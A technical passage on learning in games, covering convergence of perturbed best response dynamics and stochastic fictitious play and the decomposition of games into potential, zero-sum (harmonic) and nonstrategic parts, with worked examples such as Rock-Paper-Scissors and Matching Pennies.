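With a cost V in place of random shocks, Lyapunov functions are available for three classes of games. Consider a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs Ay and −A'x and costs V¹ and V². Let p and q be the players' perturbed best replies at the state (x, y). The Lyapunov function L is the sum of what the two players could gain, net of costs, by switching to p and q. The terms in x'Ay cancel, and what remains is strictly convex, so L is zero at one state only, the unique rest point. Its rate of change is

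L̇ = −(p − x)'(∇V¹(p) − ∇V¹(x)) − (q − y)'(∇V²(q) − ∇V²(y)).

The slope of a strictly convex function increases along any line, so both products are positive and L falls until the players reach the rest point. Convexity also implies that L falls at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ, the rate at which the gap shrinks under the best response dynamic.

Noise can select one equilibrium from many. In the two-by-three game that illustrated Moon's result, without noise, player 1's frequencies can keep moving forever. Under the logit rule with a noise level of 0.1, they converge to an even split, and player 2 chooses the third column, its only equilibrium strategy, about 86 per cent of the time.

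Almost the same argument applies to symmetric two-player games with an evolutionarily stable state that uses every strategy. The limit is again the unique rest point of the perturbed dynamic, which is close to the evolutionarily stable state if the shocks are small.

In a potential game, the Lyapunov function is the potential minus the players' costs, and it rises along every solution. This alone does not rule out chain recurrent states that are not rest points. If the function took a whole range of values on a connected set of rest points, small jumps could carry the process down through the set, and it could then climb back up elsewhere. Hofbauer and Sandholm exclude this under either of two assumptions. The first is that the shocks have a sufficiently smooth distribution, since a theorem of Arthur Sard then implies that the function's values at rest points cannot fill an interval. The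 second is that every rest point is hyperbolic, which means that small deviations from it grow or shrink exponentially in every direction. If every rest point is hyperbolic, there are finitely many of them, and the process almost surely converges to a stable one because the shocks push it away from the others.

If two players pool their records while repeatedly playing the 1–2 coordination game at noise 0.1, the frequency of strategy 1 thus converges almost surely to a value near 0 or near 1, not to 0.694. The first choices do not determine which value it approaches, because the early steps are large enough to carry the frequency into either basin. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) applies the result to the minority game, in which players choose between two options and do better on the less popular one. Because this game has a potential, the perturbed best response dynamic converges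 to its quantal response equilibria.

The results also cover some games that don't meet the definitions. Multiplying a player's payoffs by three has the same effect on choices as dividing that player's shocks by three, and a payoff term that depends only on the player's own strategy can be treated as part of the shock. Learning therefore also converges in Matching Pennies with higher stakes for player 2, although rescaling payoffs or adding such terms can move the rest point.

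### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game, each player's strategies are ordered, and a player gains more by moving to a higher strategy when opponents choose higher strategies. For example, suppose two partners each choose effort 0, 1 or 2, and each earns the product of the two efforts minus the cost of their own. One more unit of effort raises a partner's payoff by the other's effort minus the extra cost, so the gain is larger when the other's effort is higher. The 1–2 coordination game is also supermodular.

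Such games need not have a potential, and Hofbauer and Sandholm ordered mixed strategies by stochastic dominance instead of using a Lyapunov function. For example, the mixture (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) over efforts 0, 1 and 2 dominates (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) because it puts more probability on effort 1 or above (0.7 against 0.5) and on effort 2 (0.3 against 0.2). If opponents shift to dominating mixtures, a player's perturbed best reply also shifts upwards. As a result, a solution of the dynamic that starts above another in this order always stays above it. Such a system is called strongly monotone.

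This implies there is a lowest and a highest rest point, with all chain recurrent states between them. If the two coincide, every solution converges to that point, since the solutions from the lowest and highest possible states squeeze all the others towards it. Otherwise, the solution from almost every starting point converges to a rest point. The exceptions lie on surfaces one dimension smaller than the state space, such as the boundary between two basins of attraction.

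Hofbauer and Sandholm show that exceptions do occur in a game where five or more players are arranged in a ring, and each earns 1 for matching the next player's choice between two strategies and 0 otherwise. There are two stable rest points, one near each pure equilibrium, and an unstable one where every player mixes evenly. If the shocks are small enough, almost all solutions that start on the boundary between the two basins approach a cycle on that boundary. With five players and the logit rule, this requires noise below about 0.15.

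The monotonicity argument requires random shocks and does not extend to every cost function V. It also fails for the replicator dynamic when players have more than two strategies.

In 2002, Hofbauer and Sandholm could rule out stochastic fictitious play following one of these cycles for ever only if the rest point was unique or the state space had at most two dimensions. Benaïm had conjectured that the process always avoids such surfaces, and Benaïm and Faure proved it in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010). Earlier arguments required smoother surfaces than mathematicians could guarantee. Benaïm and Faure's proof relies on the remaining shocks after n rounds still pushing the process off the surface by a distance of order 1/√n. The dynamic then magnifies this distance faster than later shocks can cancel it.

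The table gives the results for each class. Those for stochastic fictitious play hold with probability one, whatever the players choose in the first round.

| Class of game | Perturbed best response dynamic | Stochastic fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Every solution converges to the only rest point | Converges to that rest point |
| Symmetric two-player, with an evolutionarily stable state that uses every strategy | Every solution converges to the only rest point | Converges to that rest point |
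| Potential, any number of players | Every solution approaches a connected set of rest points | Approaches such a set if the shocks are smooth enough; converges to one stable rest point if all are hyperbolic and the dynamic is twice differentiable |
| Strictly supermodular, any number of players | Solutions from almost all starting points converge to a single rest point | Approaches a set of rest points, none linearly unstable; converges to a single one under the logit rule |

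Because choice probabilities vary continuously with the frequencies, the players' behaviour converges whenever their frequencies do.

### Large populations and virtual payoffs

The perturbed best response dynamic also describes a large population whose members occasionally revise their strategies, each best-responding to the current state after a random shock to their payoffs. In *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (2001), Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that it also describes a population whose members have lasting differences in taste. They extended the convergence results to population games with non-linear payoffs, including all stable games, in the 2007 article that grew out of this work.

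Their main tool is the virtual payoff of a strategy, its payoff minus the marginal cost of using it, F(x) − ∇V(x). Under the logit rule, this is Fᵢ − η ln xᵢ, up to a constant that is the same for every strategy, so rare strategies get a bonus. Rest points are exactly the states at which all virtual payoffs are equal. The logit dynamic can violate positive correlation with actual payoffs, but it always satisfies the condition with virtual payoffs. If y is the perturbed best reply to x, then F(x) equals ∇V(y) up to a constant, and the product of the direction of motion with the virtual payoffs is

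(y − x)'(∇V(y) − ∇V(x)),

which is positive unless y = x, because V is strictly convex.

This explains why Scissors, the worst strategy, grows under the logit rule in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors at the state (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with noise 0.5. The virtual payoffs are 0.06 for Rock, 1.10 for Paper and 0.85 for Scissors, so Scissors ranks second. The inner product of these payoffs with the direction of motion is 0.44, which equals the rate at which the logit Lyapunov function falls at this state.

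In any stable game, the Lyapunov function changes at the rate ẋ'DF(x)ẋ minus this product, so it falls until the population is at rest. Subtracting ∇V also makes a stable game strictly stable in its virtual payoffs, so the perturbed dynamic has a single rest point, which attracts every solution even if the original game has a continuum of equilibria. This result covers many games that are neither zero-sum nor potential, such as the three roads with one-way spillovers.

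For a finite population, Hofbauer and Sandholm distinguish two kinds of convergence. In the medium run, to which Kurtz's theorem applies, a large population reaches a rest point and stays nearby for a long but finite time. In the long run, errors eventually move it away, but the share of time it spends near stable rest points approaches one as the population grows. For potential games, this result assumes finitely many rest points. In the 1–2 coordination game at noise 0.1, a population that starts at 90 per cent stays near 100 per cent in the medium run, but in the long run it also comes near 0.

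This model and stochastic fictitious play behave differently on the circle. In this model, a population whose average motion runs around the circle spends nearly all its time near the rest point, where it moves slowest. Under stochastic fictitious play, the state is an average of past choices, and it keeps travelling around the whole circle.

### Games with separate roles

If players in different roles interact only with each other, noise can stabilize mixed equilibria in few games other than zero-sum ones. In *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004) proved that in two-player games, an isolated equilibrium that uses every strategy is stable under all cost functions V, at arbitrarily small noise, only if the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. In rescaled zero-sum games, every solution converges.

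Near such an equilibrium, small deviations grow at rates μ/ε − 1, where ε is the size of the noise and the numbers μ depend on the payoffs and on the curvature of the costs. The payoffs to a player's strategies don't depend on that player's own mixture, so the μ add up to zero. If one of them has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable once ε is small enough. Otherwise they are all purely imaginary, and every deviation dies out at the rate e⁻ᵗ. Hofbauer and Hopkins showed that only rescaled zero-sum games have purely imaginary μ whatever the costs are.

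In Matching Pennies under the logit rule, the eigenvalues at the even split are −1 ± i/η, so play spirals into the even split at any noise level η. If both players instead win 1 when the coins match and lose 1 when they differ, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 1/η, and the even split is unstable when η is below 1. The replicator dynamic in Matching Pennies has eigenvalues ±i, so play circles the even split. It lacks the −1, which comes from players moving towards a target under the logit rule.

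For rescaled partnership games, every solution approaches the set of rest points, but the rest points near an isolated equilibrium with all strategies in use are unstable under all cost functions when the noise is small. In other games, stability can depend on the distribution of the shocks. Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg found that in many games with three strategies per player, the mixed equilibrium is stable under some distributions. Hofbauer and Hopkins answer that results that hold for all distributions are more useful, because nobody knows which one describes real people. Their proof has to allow every cost function, including those that no random shock can generate. They conjecture that the result also holds for random shocks alone.

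### Continuous strategy sets

*Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets* (Perkins and Leslie, 2014) extended the model to players who choose a number from an interval, such as a price. Under the logit rule, a player next chooses action a with probability density proportional to exp(r(a)/η), where r(a) is the expected payoff from a against the opponent's past choices.

The record of past play is always a finite list of points, while the logit reply is a smooth density. If one measures distance by the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, the two stay as far apart as possible however long the players continue. Perkins and Leslie therefore use a distance under which two distributions are close if every gradually varying function has a similar average under both. They prove the stochastic approximation theorem for this infinite-dimensional setting. In two-player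 zero-sum games whose payoffs are bounded and do not change too steeply, stochastic fictitious play converges to a logit equilibrium. A variant for a single population converges in negative definite games, the continuous-action counterpart of strictly stable games.

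## Splitting a game into potential, zero-sum and trivial parts

Most games are neither potential games nor zero-sum games, and most are not stable, so the convergence theorems do not apply to them directly. But every game is a sum of simpler ones. Adding two games with the same players and strategies means adding each player's payoffs for each outcome, and multiplying a game by a number means multiplying every payoff by that number. Games of a fixed size therefore form a vector space. This space has nine dimensions for symmetric games with three strategies, one for each entry of the matrix A, and 2m₁m₂ dimensions for two-player games with m₁ and m₂ strategies.

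The potential games form a subspace, since adding two potential games adds their potentials. The games that are zero-sum up to strategic equivalence also form a subspace. Stable games do not, because reversing the sign of all payoffs in a strictly stable game gives a game that is not stable.

### Common interest and conflict

The simplest split gives both players the average of their two payoffs and puts the rest into a zero-sum game:

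(U¹, U²) = (½(U¹ + U²), ½(U¹ + U²)) + (½(U¹ − U²), ½(U² − U¹)).

A game can be written as the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game in only one way. However, this split depends on payoff terms that don't affect anyone's choices. A game is nonstrategic if no player's choice affects their own payoff. Adding a nonstrategic game to another leaves every gain from switching strategies unchanged, so two games that differ only by a nonstrategic game are strategically equivalent and have the same Nash equilibria.

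An example in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows the ambiguity. Each player earns 1 by choosing the first of two strategies and −1 by choosing the second, whatever the other player does. Switching to the first strategy therefore gains a player 2, which the formula splits equally between the common-interest and zero-sum halves. If we add 1 to each player's payoff when the opponent chooses the first strategy and subtract 1 when the opponent chooses the second, both players always earn the same amount (2, 0 or −2). If we reverse the signs of these adjustments, the game becomes zero-sum. Neither change affects what a player gains by switching, so the same incentives can look like common interest, conflict or an equal mixture of the two.

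Nonstrategic terms affect how good an equilibrium is for the players. In Weibull's Prisoner's Dilemma, subtracting 6 from a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates and 3 whenever the opponent defects leaves the gains from defecting unchanged. But mutual defection now gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation gives −2, so both players do best when both defect. Candogan and colleagues prove that in any game with a pure equilibrium, the nonstrategic part can be changed so that the pure equilibria are exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without making another worse off.

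### Active and passive players

One can remove the nonstrategic part by subtracting, from each player's payoffs, their mean over that player's own strategies. Sandholm averages over the other players' strategies too. Let Φ again be the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean, and Ξ the matrix that replaces every entry by the mean. Since Φ + Ξ is the identity, any payoff matrix U equals

ΦUΦ + ΦUΞ + ΞUΦ + ΞUΞ.

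In each of the four terms, Φ on a player's side of U means that the player is active, and Ξ means that the player is passive. A passive player's choice has no effect, and payoffs are averaged as if that player mixed evenly over all strategies. ΦUΞ, for example, contains the row means of U minus the overall mean. In ΦUΦ both players are active, and each entry equals the corresponding entry of U minus its row mean and column mean, plus the overall mean.

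A game with p players has 2ᵖ components, one for each set of active players. Playing the original game amounts to playing all the components at once with the same strategies. Sandholm proves that a game is a potential game if and only if, in every component, all active players have the same payoffs.

For two players this reduces to one equation, ΦU¹Φ = ΦU²Φ. It must hold in a potential game, because each player's payoff there is the potential plus a term that does not depend on the player's own choice, and Φ on that player's side removes the extra term. Conversely, if the equation holds, then

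V = ΦU¹Φ + ΦU¹Ξ + ΞU²Φ

is a potential, since it differs from each player's payoff only by terms that this player cannot influence. For Weibull's Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula gives −1.5 at mutual cooperation, −0.5 if one player defects and 2.5 at mutual defection. These are the values 0, 1 and 4 found earlier, shifted so that they average zero over the four outcomes. In a symmetric game, U² is the transpose of U¹ = A, so the test is whether ΦAΦ is symmetric.

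For larger games, Sandholm gives a version that compares two players at a time while the others' strategies stay fixed. With three players and ten strategies each, it requires 2,430 equations, while Monderer and Shapley's test requires checking 60,750 squares. Sandholm cites an unpublished result by Hino that it is enough to check squares of neighbouring strategies, which also reduces Monderer and Shapley's test to 2,430 equations.

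### Three perpendicular parts

Hwang and Rey-Bellet separate common interest from conflict, whereas Sandholm's components separate players. They define the inner product of two games as the sum of the products of corresponding payoffs, and call the games orthogonal if this sum is zero. The anti-potential part of a game is the component orthogonal to all potential games, which is what remains after subtracting the closest potential game.

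A symmetric game has a potential if its matrix is a symmetric matrix plus a constant for each column. Let N be a skew-symmetric matrix whose rows and columns all sum to zero. Its inner product with any symmetric matrix is zero because the contributions from entries (i, j) and (j, i) cancel. Its inner product with any matrix of column constants is zero because each column of N sums to zero. So every such N is orthogonal to all potential games, which makes it anti-potential, and counting dimensions shows that there are no other anti-potential games.

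With three strategies, the anti-potential games are the multiples of Rock-Paper-Scissors. With more than three, they are sums of games in which three strategies form a Rock-Paper-Scissors game and the others always earn zero. For example, adding the game on strategies 1, 2 and 3 to the one on 1, 3 and 4 cancels the payoffs between 1 and 3 and leaves a cycle of four, in which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 4. The three-strategy test for potential games requires a game's inner product with every such Rock-Paper-Scissors game to be zero.

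Similarly, the games orthogonal to all zero-sum games are the symmetric matrices whose rows sum to zero. These are games of pure common interest, and they form the second part of the split. The third part consists of the games that are both potential and zero-sum up to strategic equivalence. The matrix ΦAΦ is symmetric for the former and skew-symmetric for the latter. If both hold, ΦAΦ is zero, which means Aᵢⱼ = rᵢ + cⱼ for some numbers rᵢ and cⱼ.

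Any symmetric game A therefore splits into three parts. The symmetric half of ΦAΦ is the common-interest part, the skew-symmetric half is the anti-potential part, and the remainder, A − ΦAΦ, lies in the overlap of the two classes. The three parts are orthogonal and unique, and the table gives their dimensions.

| Number of strategies | Anti-potential part | Common-interest part | Overlap | All symmetric games |
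|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 36 | 45 | 19 | 100 |
| l | (l − 1)(l − 2)/2 | l(l − 1)/2 | 2l − 1 | l² |

With three strategies, the potential games thus have 3 + 5 = 8 dimensions and the zero-sum games have 1 + 5 = 6. One equation therefore identifies the potential games, and three identify the zero-sum games.

### Games that are both potential and zero-sum

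In a game with Aᵢⱼ = rᵢ + cⱼ, the strategy with the highest rᵢ is the best reply to every strategy, so it is dominant unless another strategy ties with it. The Prisoner's Dilemma with rows (4, 0) and (5, 1) is an example, since defecting always gains 1. The set of all games with a dominant strategy is larger than the overlap, although Hwang and Rey-Bellet's 2011 paper describes them as the same set. In Weibull's Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is also dominant, but it gains 1 or 3 depending on the opponent's strategy, so the game has a common-interest part with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

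The overlap also explains zero-sum Rock-Paper-Scissors games with unequal stakes. Suppose Paper wins 1 from Rock, Rock wins 1 from Scissors and Scissors wins 4 from Paper. The anti-potential part is Rock-Paper-Scissors with every stake equal to the average, 2. The rest is equivalent to a game in which Rock always earns 0, Paper −1 and Scissors 1.

With more than two players, a game can be in both classes without having dominant strategies. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) gives the example of three firms that sell the same good at a price that falls linearly with total output. The competition between firms 1 and 2 costs each of them βq₁q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs and β is the slope of the price. Firm 3 has no influence on this term, so adding any multiple of it to firm 3's payoff doesn't change firm 3's incentives. If firm 3 also loses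 βq₁q₂, all three have the same payoff from this term, and if it gains 2βq₁q₂, the three payoffs sum to zero. The same adjustment works for the other pairs, and a similar one works for each firm's other revenue and costs. Each firm's best output still depends on what the others produce, so no firm has a dominant strategy. With only two firms, there is no third firm's payoff to adjust, and the game is a potential game but not a zero-sum one.

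### A game with all the parts

The 2016 paper illustrates the split with a symmetric game whose matrix A has the rows (4, −1, 1), (1, 2, −2) and (−1, 0, 2). It also covers continuous strategy sets by replacing averages with integrals.

The row means are 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, the column means are the same, and the overall mean is 2/3. To get ΦAΦ, one subtracts 4/3 + 4/3 − 2/3 = 2 from the top left entry, 4/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 1 from the other entries in the first row and column, and 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0 from the remaining four. The result has rows (2, −2, 0), (0, 2, −2) and (−2, 0, 2). Half the sum of this matrix and its transpose is the common-interest part, and half the difference is the anti-potential part. The subtracted numbers form the overlap, which is the sum of a dominant-strategy game and a nonstrategic game.

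| Part | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest: a coordination game | (2, −1, −1) | (−1, 2, −1) | (−1, −1, 2) |
| Anti-potential: standard Rock-Paper-Scissors | (0, −1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Dominant-strategy game | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Nonstrategic game | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Sum | (4, −1, 1) | (1, 2, −2) | (−1, 0, 2) |

One can also find the Rock-Paper-Scissors part directly. The inner product of A with the Rock-Paper-Scissors matrix is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. The inner product of the Rock-Paper-Scissors matrix with itself is also 6, so its coefficient is 6/6 = 1. Because the parts are orthogonal, their squared lengths add up to that of A. The nine squared entries of A sum to 32, of which the coordination game accounts for 18, Rock-Paper-Scissors for 6 and the overlap for 8. The last two games in the table are not unique,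 because one can add a constant to every entry of one and subtract it from every entry of the other.

The game has seven symmetric equilibria, one for each non-empty set of strategies. They include the three pure states and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), where all three strategies are in use and each earns 1/2. The coordination game alone also has seven, whereas Rock-Paper-Scissors and the dominant-strategy game have one each. Hwang and Rey-Bellet vary the weights of Rock-Paper-Scissors and the dominant-strategy game. Dropping the dominant-strategy game and multiplying Rock-Paper-Scissors by more than 3 leaves only the equilibrium with an even split, because in each pure state the strategy that beats the one in use then earns more. Dropping Rock-Paper-Scissors instead and multiplying the dominant-strategy game by more than 3 leaves only the equilibrium where everyone plays strategy 1.

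### Games with separate roles

For a two-player game that need not be symmetric, the anti-potential part gives player 1 the payoffs ½(ΦU¹Φ − ΦU²Φ) and player 2 their negative, and the common-interest part gives both players ½(ΦU¹Φ + ΦU²Φ). Each of these parts has (m₁ − 1)(m₂ − 1) dimensions, and the overlap has the remaining 2(m₁ + m₂ − 1). With three strategies per player, the dimensions are 4, 4 and 10, for a total of 18.

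The basic anti-potential games here are versions of Matching Pennies, in which each player has two strategies that matter and all others give both players zero. Rock-Paper-Scissors is the difference of two such games, one involving player 1's first two strategies and player 2's last two, and the other involving player 1's last two and player 2's first two.

### Tests for zero-sum and stable games

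A symmetric game is zero-sum up to strategic equivalence if and only if, for every pair of strategies,

Aᵢⱼ + Aⱼᵢ = Aᵢᵢ + Aⱼⱼ.

Suppose first that A is a skew-symmetric matrix K plus a constant γⱼ in each column j. The diagonal entries of K are zero, so Aᵢᵢ = γᵢ for every i. In the sum Aᵢⱼ + Aⱼᵢ, the entries of K cancel, leaving γᵢ + γⱼ = Aᵢᵢ + Aⱼⱼ. For the converse, suppose the equation holds and subtract Aⱼⱼ from every entry of column j. The new entries at (i, j) and (j, i) are Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼⱼ and Aⱼᵢ − Aᵢᵢ, which add up to zero by the equation, so the new matrix is skew-symmetric. The Prisoner's Dilemma with rows (4, 0) and (5, 1) satisfies the equation, since 0 + 5 = 4 + 1. The three-strategy game in the table does not, since −1 + 1 ≠ 4 + 2.

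The same equation shows that every null stable symmetric game is zero-sum up to strategic equivalence. In a null stable game, z'Az = 0 for every z whose entries sum to zero. Let z move agents from strategy j to strategy i, so that zᵢ = 1, zⱼ = −1 and all other entries are zero. Then

z'Az = Aᵢᵢ + Aⱼⱼ − Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼᵢ,

and setting this to zero for each pair gives the test.

With separate roles, the stability expression for displacements u and v of the two populations is u'(U¹ + U²)v. Suppose it is always zero, and let u move agents from strategy k to i and v from l to j. The sum M = U¹ + U² then satisfies Mᵢⱼ − Mᵢₗ = Mₖⱼ − Mₖₗ, so a change of column has the same effect in every row, and Mᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βⱼ for some numbers αᵢ and βⱼ. Subtracting βⱼ from player 1's payoffs and αᵢ from player 2's makes the payoffs add up to zero. Neither player can influence the amount subtracted from their own payoff,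 so the original game is zero-sum up to strategic equivalence.

In a symmetric game, whether the game is stable depends only on the common-interest part S. The anti-potential part and the overlap are both zero-sum up to strategic equivalence, so they contribute nothing to z'Az. As S is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. One is (1, …, 1), with eigenvalue zero, and the entries of all the others sum to zero. Writing z as a combination of these others, with coefficients ξₖ on eigenvectors of length one and eigenvalues λₖ, gives

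z'Az = Σₖ λₖξₖ².

The game is strictly stable if and only if all the λₖ are negative, and stable if and only if none is positive. In the three-strategy game with all the parts, both λₖ are 3. The game with rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 5) and (1, 5, 0) was the earlier example of a game that passes every pairwise check but is not stable. Its eigenvalues are −5 and 1/3, and the eigenvector for 1/3 is (−2, 1, 1).

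Hwang and Rey-Bellet also give a sufficient condition that does not require computing eigenvalues. Since the rows of S sum to zero, z'Sz is minus the sum of Sᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all pairs, so the game is strictly stable if every off-diagonal entry of S is positive. With three strategies and off-diagonal entries a, b and c, the game is strictly stable exactly when a + b + c and ab + bc + ca are both positive, so one of them can be negative, as with 2, 2 and −0.5.

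### Deviations as flows on a graph

Candogan and colleagues derive a similar split in a different way, and theirs applies directly to any number of players. They draw a graph with one node for each combination of strategies and an edge between any two combinations that differ in only one player's strategy. The flow along each edge equals the gain of the player who switches. Nonstrategic terms do not affect this flow, so two games have the same flow exactly when they are strategically equivalent.

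A game has a potential if its flow is a gradient, meaning that one can assign a height φ to every node so that each gain equals the difference in height. For other games, one can choose the heights that come closest, by minimizing the sum over all edges of

(gain − difference in height)².

Setting the derivative with respect to a node's height to zero means that the flow left after subtracting the height differences has no net outflow at that node. Candogan and colleagues call such a remainder harmonic. Every game is therefore the sum of a potential part, a harmonic part and a nonstrategic part. A game is harmonic if, at every combination of pure strategies, the gains from all possible deviations by single players add up to zero.

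Candogan and colleagues prove the result with the Helmholtz decomposition, which on a general graph has a further component, flow that circulates around triangles. This component is zero here because any three strategy combinations that are all linked to one another differ only in one player's strategy, and that player's gains around the triangle sum to zero.

If player 2's stakes in Matching Pennies are tripled, then when the coins match, player 1 loses 2 by switching and player 2 gains 6. By symmetry, the best-fitting potential changes by the same amount whenever the coins go from matching to mismatching, and the number closest to both −2 and 6 is their average, 2. In the potential part, both players therefore want to mismatch. In the harmonic part, player 1 loses 4 by leaving a match and player 2 gains 4, as in ordinary Matching Pennies at double the stakes. Ordinary Matching Pennies has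 no potential part, so the split, like stability, depends on the units of each player's payoffs.

In Candogan and colleagues' first example, three players each choose one of two roads. Player 1 loses 2 for each other player on the same road. Player 2 loses 1 if player 3 is on the same road, and player 3 gains 1. In the potential part, player 1 and each of the others lose 1 when they share a road, so the potential is minus the number of players who share with player 1. The harmonic part consists of three games of Matching Pennies. Player 1 tries to avoid the other two, who try to match player 1, and player 2 tries to avoid player 3, who tries to match player 2. In the original game, player 1's choice doesn't affect player 2's payoff because its effects in the two parts cancel.

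The size of the harmonic part limits how far the equilibria of the closest potential game can be from equilibria of the original. If the payoffs of two games differ by at most ε, an agent at an equilibrium of one can gain at most 2ε by switching strategies in the other. In the three-strategy game with all the parts, removing Rock-Paper-Scissors changes payoffs by at most 1, so an agent can gain at most 2. The actual gain can be much smaller. The remaining potential game has an equilibrium at (1/9, 4/9, 4/9), where an agent could gain only 1/3 in the original game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same split of flows to define a measure called potentialness, which is zero exactly when the game is harmonic.

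### When the players have different numbers of strategies

Suppose that a two-player game contains no nonstrategic part, so that each player's payoffs sum to zero over that player's own strategies, whatever the opponent does. At the combination (i, j), player 1's gains from all possible deviations add up to

Σₖ (U¹ₖⱼ − U¹ᵢⱼ) = −m₁U¹ᵢⱼ,

because the terms U¹ₖⱼ sum to zero. Player 2's gains add up to −m₂U²ᵢⱼ in the same way. The game is thus harmonic if and only if

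m₁U¹ + m₂U² = 0.

If both players have the same number of strategies, this is the zero-sum condition, and the harmonic part equals the anti-potential part. Otherwise the two differ. For example, if player 2 in Matching Pennies gets a third strategy that pays both players zero, the game is anti-potential but not harmonic. When both players choose heads, player 1 loses 2 by switching to tails, while player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails and 1 by switching to the third strategy. These changes sum to 1 rather than 0. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 3 and player 2's by 2 makes the game harmonic. In Candogan and colleagues' split of the original game, the potential part gives both players minus one fifth of player 1's payoffs, and the harmonic part multiplies player 1's original payoffs by six fifths and player 2's by four fifths.

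The same games count as potential games in both splits, but the two splits use different measures of distance. Candogan and colleagues weight each player's payoffs by that player's number of strategies when they compute inner products, whereas Hwang and Rey-Bellet weight all payoffs equally. The potential game closest to a given game can therefore differ between the two splits.

Listing a strategy twice also changes both splits. Suppose player 2 in Matching Pennies has heads and two identical versions of tails. Player 1's average payoff over the three columns is −1/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, so the game now has a part in which tails is dominant for player 1. This happens because the average weights all strategies equally and so counts tails twice, even though the copy gives player 2 no new options.

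## What the parts reveal about the dynamics, and what they do not

When a population follows the replicator dynamic, splitting the game also splits the motion. The equation ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x'Ax] is linear in the payoff matrix A. If A is a sum of matrices, the velocity at every state is therefore the sum of the velocities that the separate games would produce. Write S for the common-interest part, N for the anti-potential part, and rᵢ + cⱼ for the entries of the overlap. The column terms cⱼ affect no incentives and cancel, and Hwang and Rey-Bellet obtain

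ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Sx)ᵢ − x'Sx] + xᵢ[rᵢ − Σₖ rₖxₖ] + xᵢ(Nx)ᵢ.

The term with S moves the population up the potential ½x'Sx, and the term with r moves it towards the strategy with the highest rᵢ. Together, these two terms follow the steepest path up ½x'Sx + Σ rₖxₖ. The term with N makes the population circulate. On its own, it keeps the product of all the shares constant and preserves the volume of any set of states. In most other zero-sum games, the dynamics preserve ordinary volume only after a change of speed.

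The projection dynamic is also linear in payoffs while the state is inside the simplex, but the best response, BNN and Smith dynamics are not. For the earlier three-strategy game that contains all the parts, the table shows how fast the share of strategy 2 changes at the state (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), in each part alone and in the whole game.

| Dynamic | Coordination part | Dominant-strategy part | Rock-Paper-Scissors part | Sum of the three | Whole game |
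|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.15 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Projection | −0.10 | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| BNN | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Best response | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Smith | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

For the BNN and best response dynamics, even the sign is wrong. Strategy 2's payoff is 0.5 above the average in the Rock-Paper-Scissors part but 0.58 below the average in the whole game, so BNN agents in the whole game never switch to it.

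### Rock-Paper-Scissors with unequal stakes

If a win has payoff w and a loss has payoff −l, the payoff matrix is a weighted sum of two matrices. The first, with weight (w − l)/2, has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, and is a potential game. The second, with weight (w + l)/2, is standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. For example, Rock's payoff against Paper is (w − l)/2 − (w + l)/2 = −l.

The sum of the logarithms of the shares is constant under the circulating part, so we can see what the potential part does to it. Under the replicator dynamic, ln xᵢ grows at the rate (Ax)ᵢ − x'Ax. Each column of A sums to w − l, so the three payoffs (Ax)ᵢ also add up to w − l. The average payoff x'Ax is (w − l)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁), because the contributions of standard Rock-Paper-Scissors cancel. Therefore

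d/dt (ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃) = (w − l)[1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)].

The bracket is zero at the centre and positive everywhere else. At (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) it is 1 − 3 × 0.27 = 0.19. The sum of logarithms there rises at the rate 0.19 if w = 2 and l = 1, stays constant if both are 1, and falls at the rate 0.19 if w = 1 and l = 2. When the sum rises, the population approaches the centre, where the sum is largest. When it falls, at least one share eventually stays close to zero.

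The potential itself is less useful as a Lyapunov function. With w = 11 and l = 10, it is half of x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁, which is also highest at the centre, where the population ends up. But at (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) the potential falls at the rate 0.15 because of the circulating part. The quantity that the circulating part conserves does work as a Lyapunov function here, because the potential part changes it in only one direction.

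Hwang and Rey-Bellet generalize this to any number of strategies n. If every off-diagonal entry of S is positive and the game has no drift term, the sum of the logarithms rises at the rate

n Σ Sᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of strategies. The even split is then the only equilibrium, it is evolutionarily stable, and every population that starts with all strategies in use converges to it, whatever the anti-potential part is. An example is the five-strategy version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which each strategy beats two others and loses to the remaining two, provided that a win is worth more than a loss costs. A drift term would move the equilibrium away from the even split, and the Lyapunov function is then the relative entropy used earlier for stable games.

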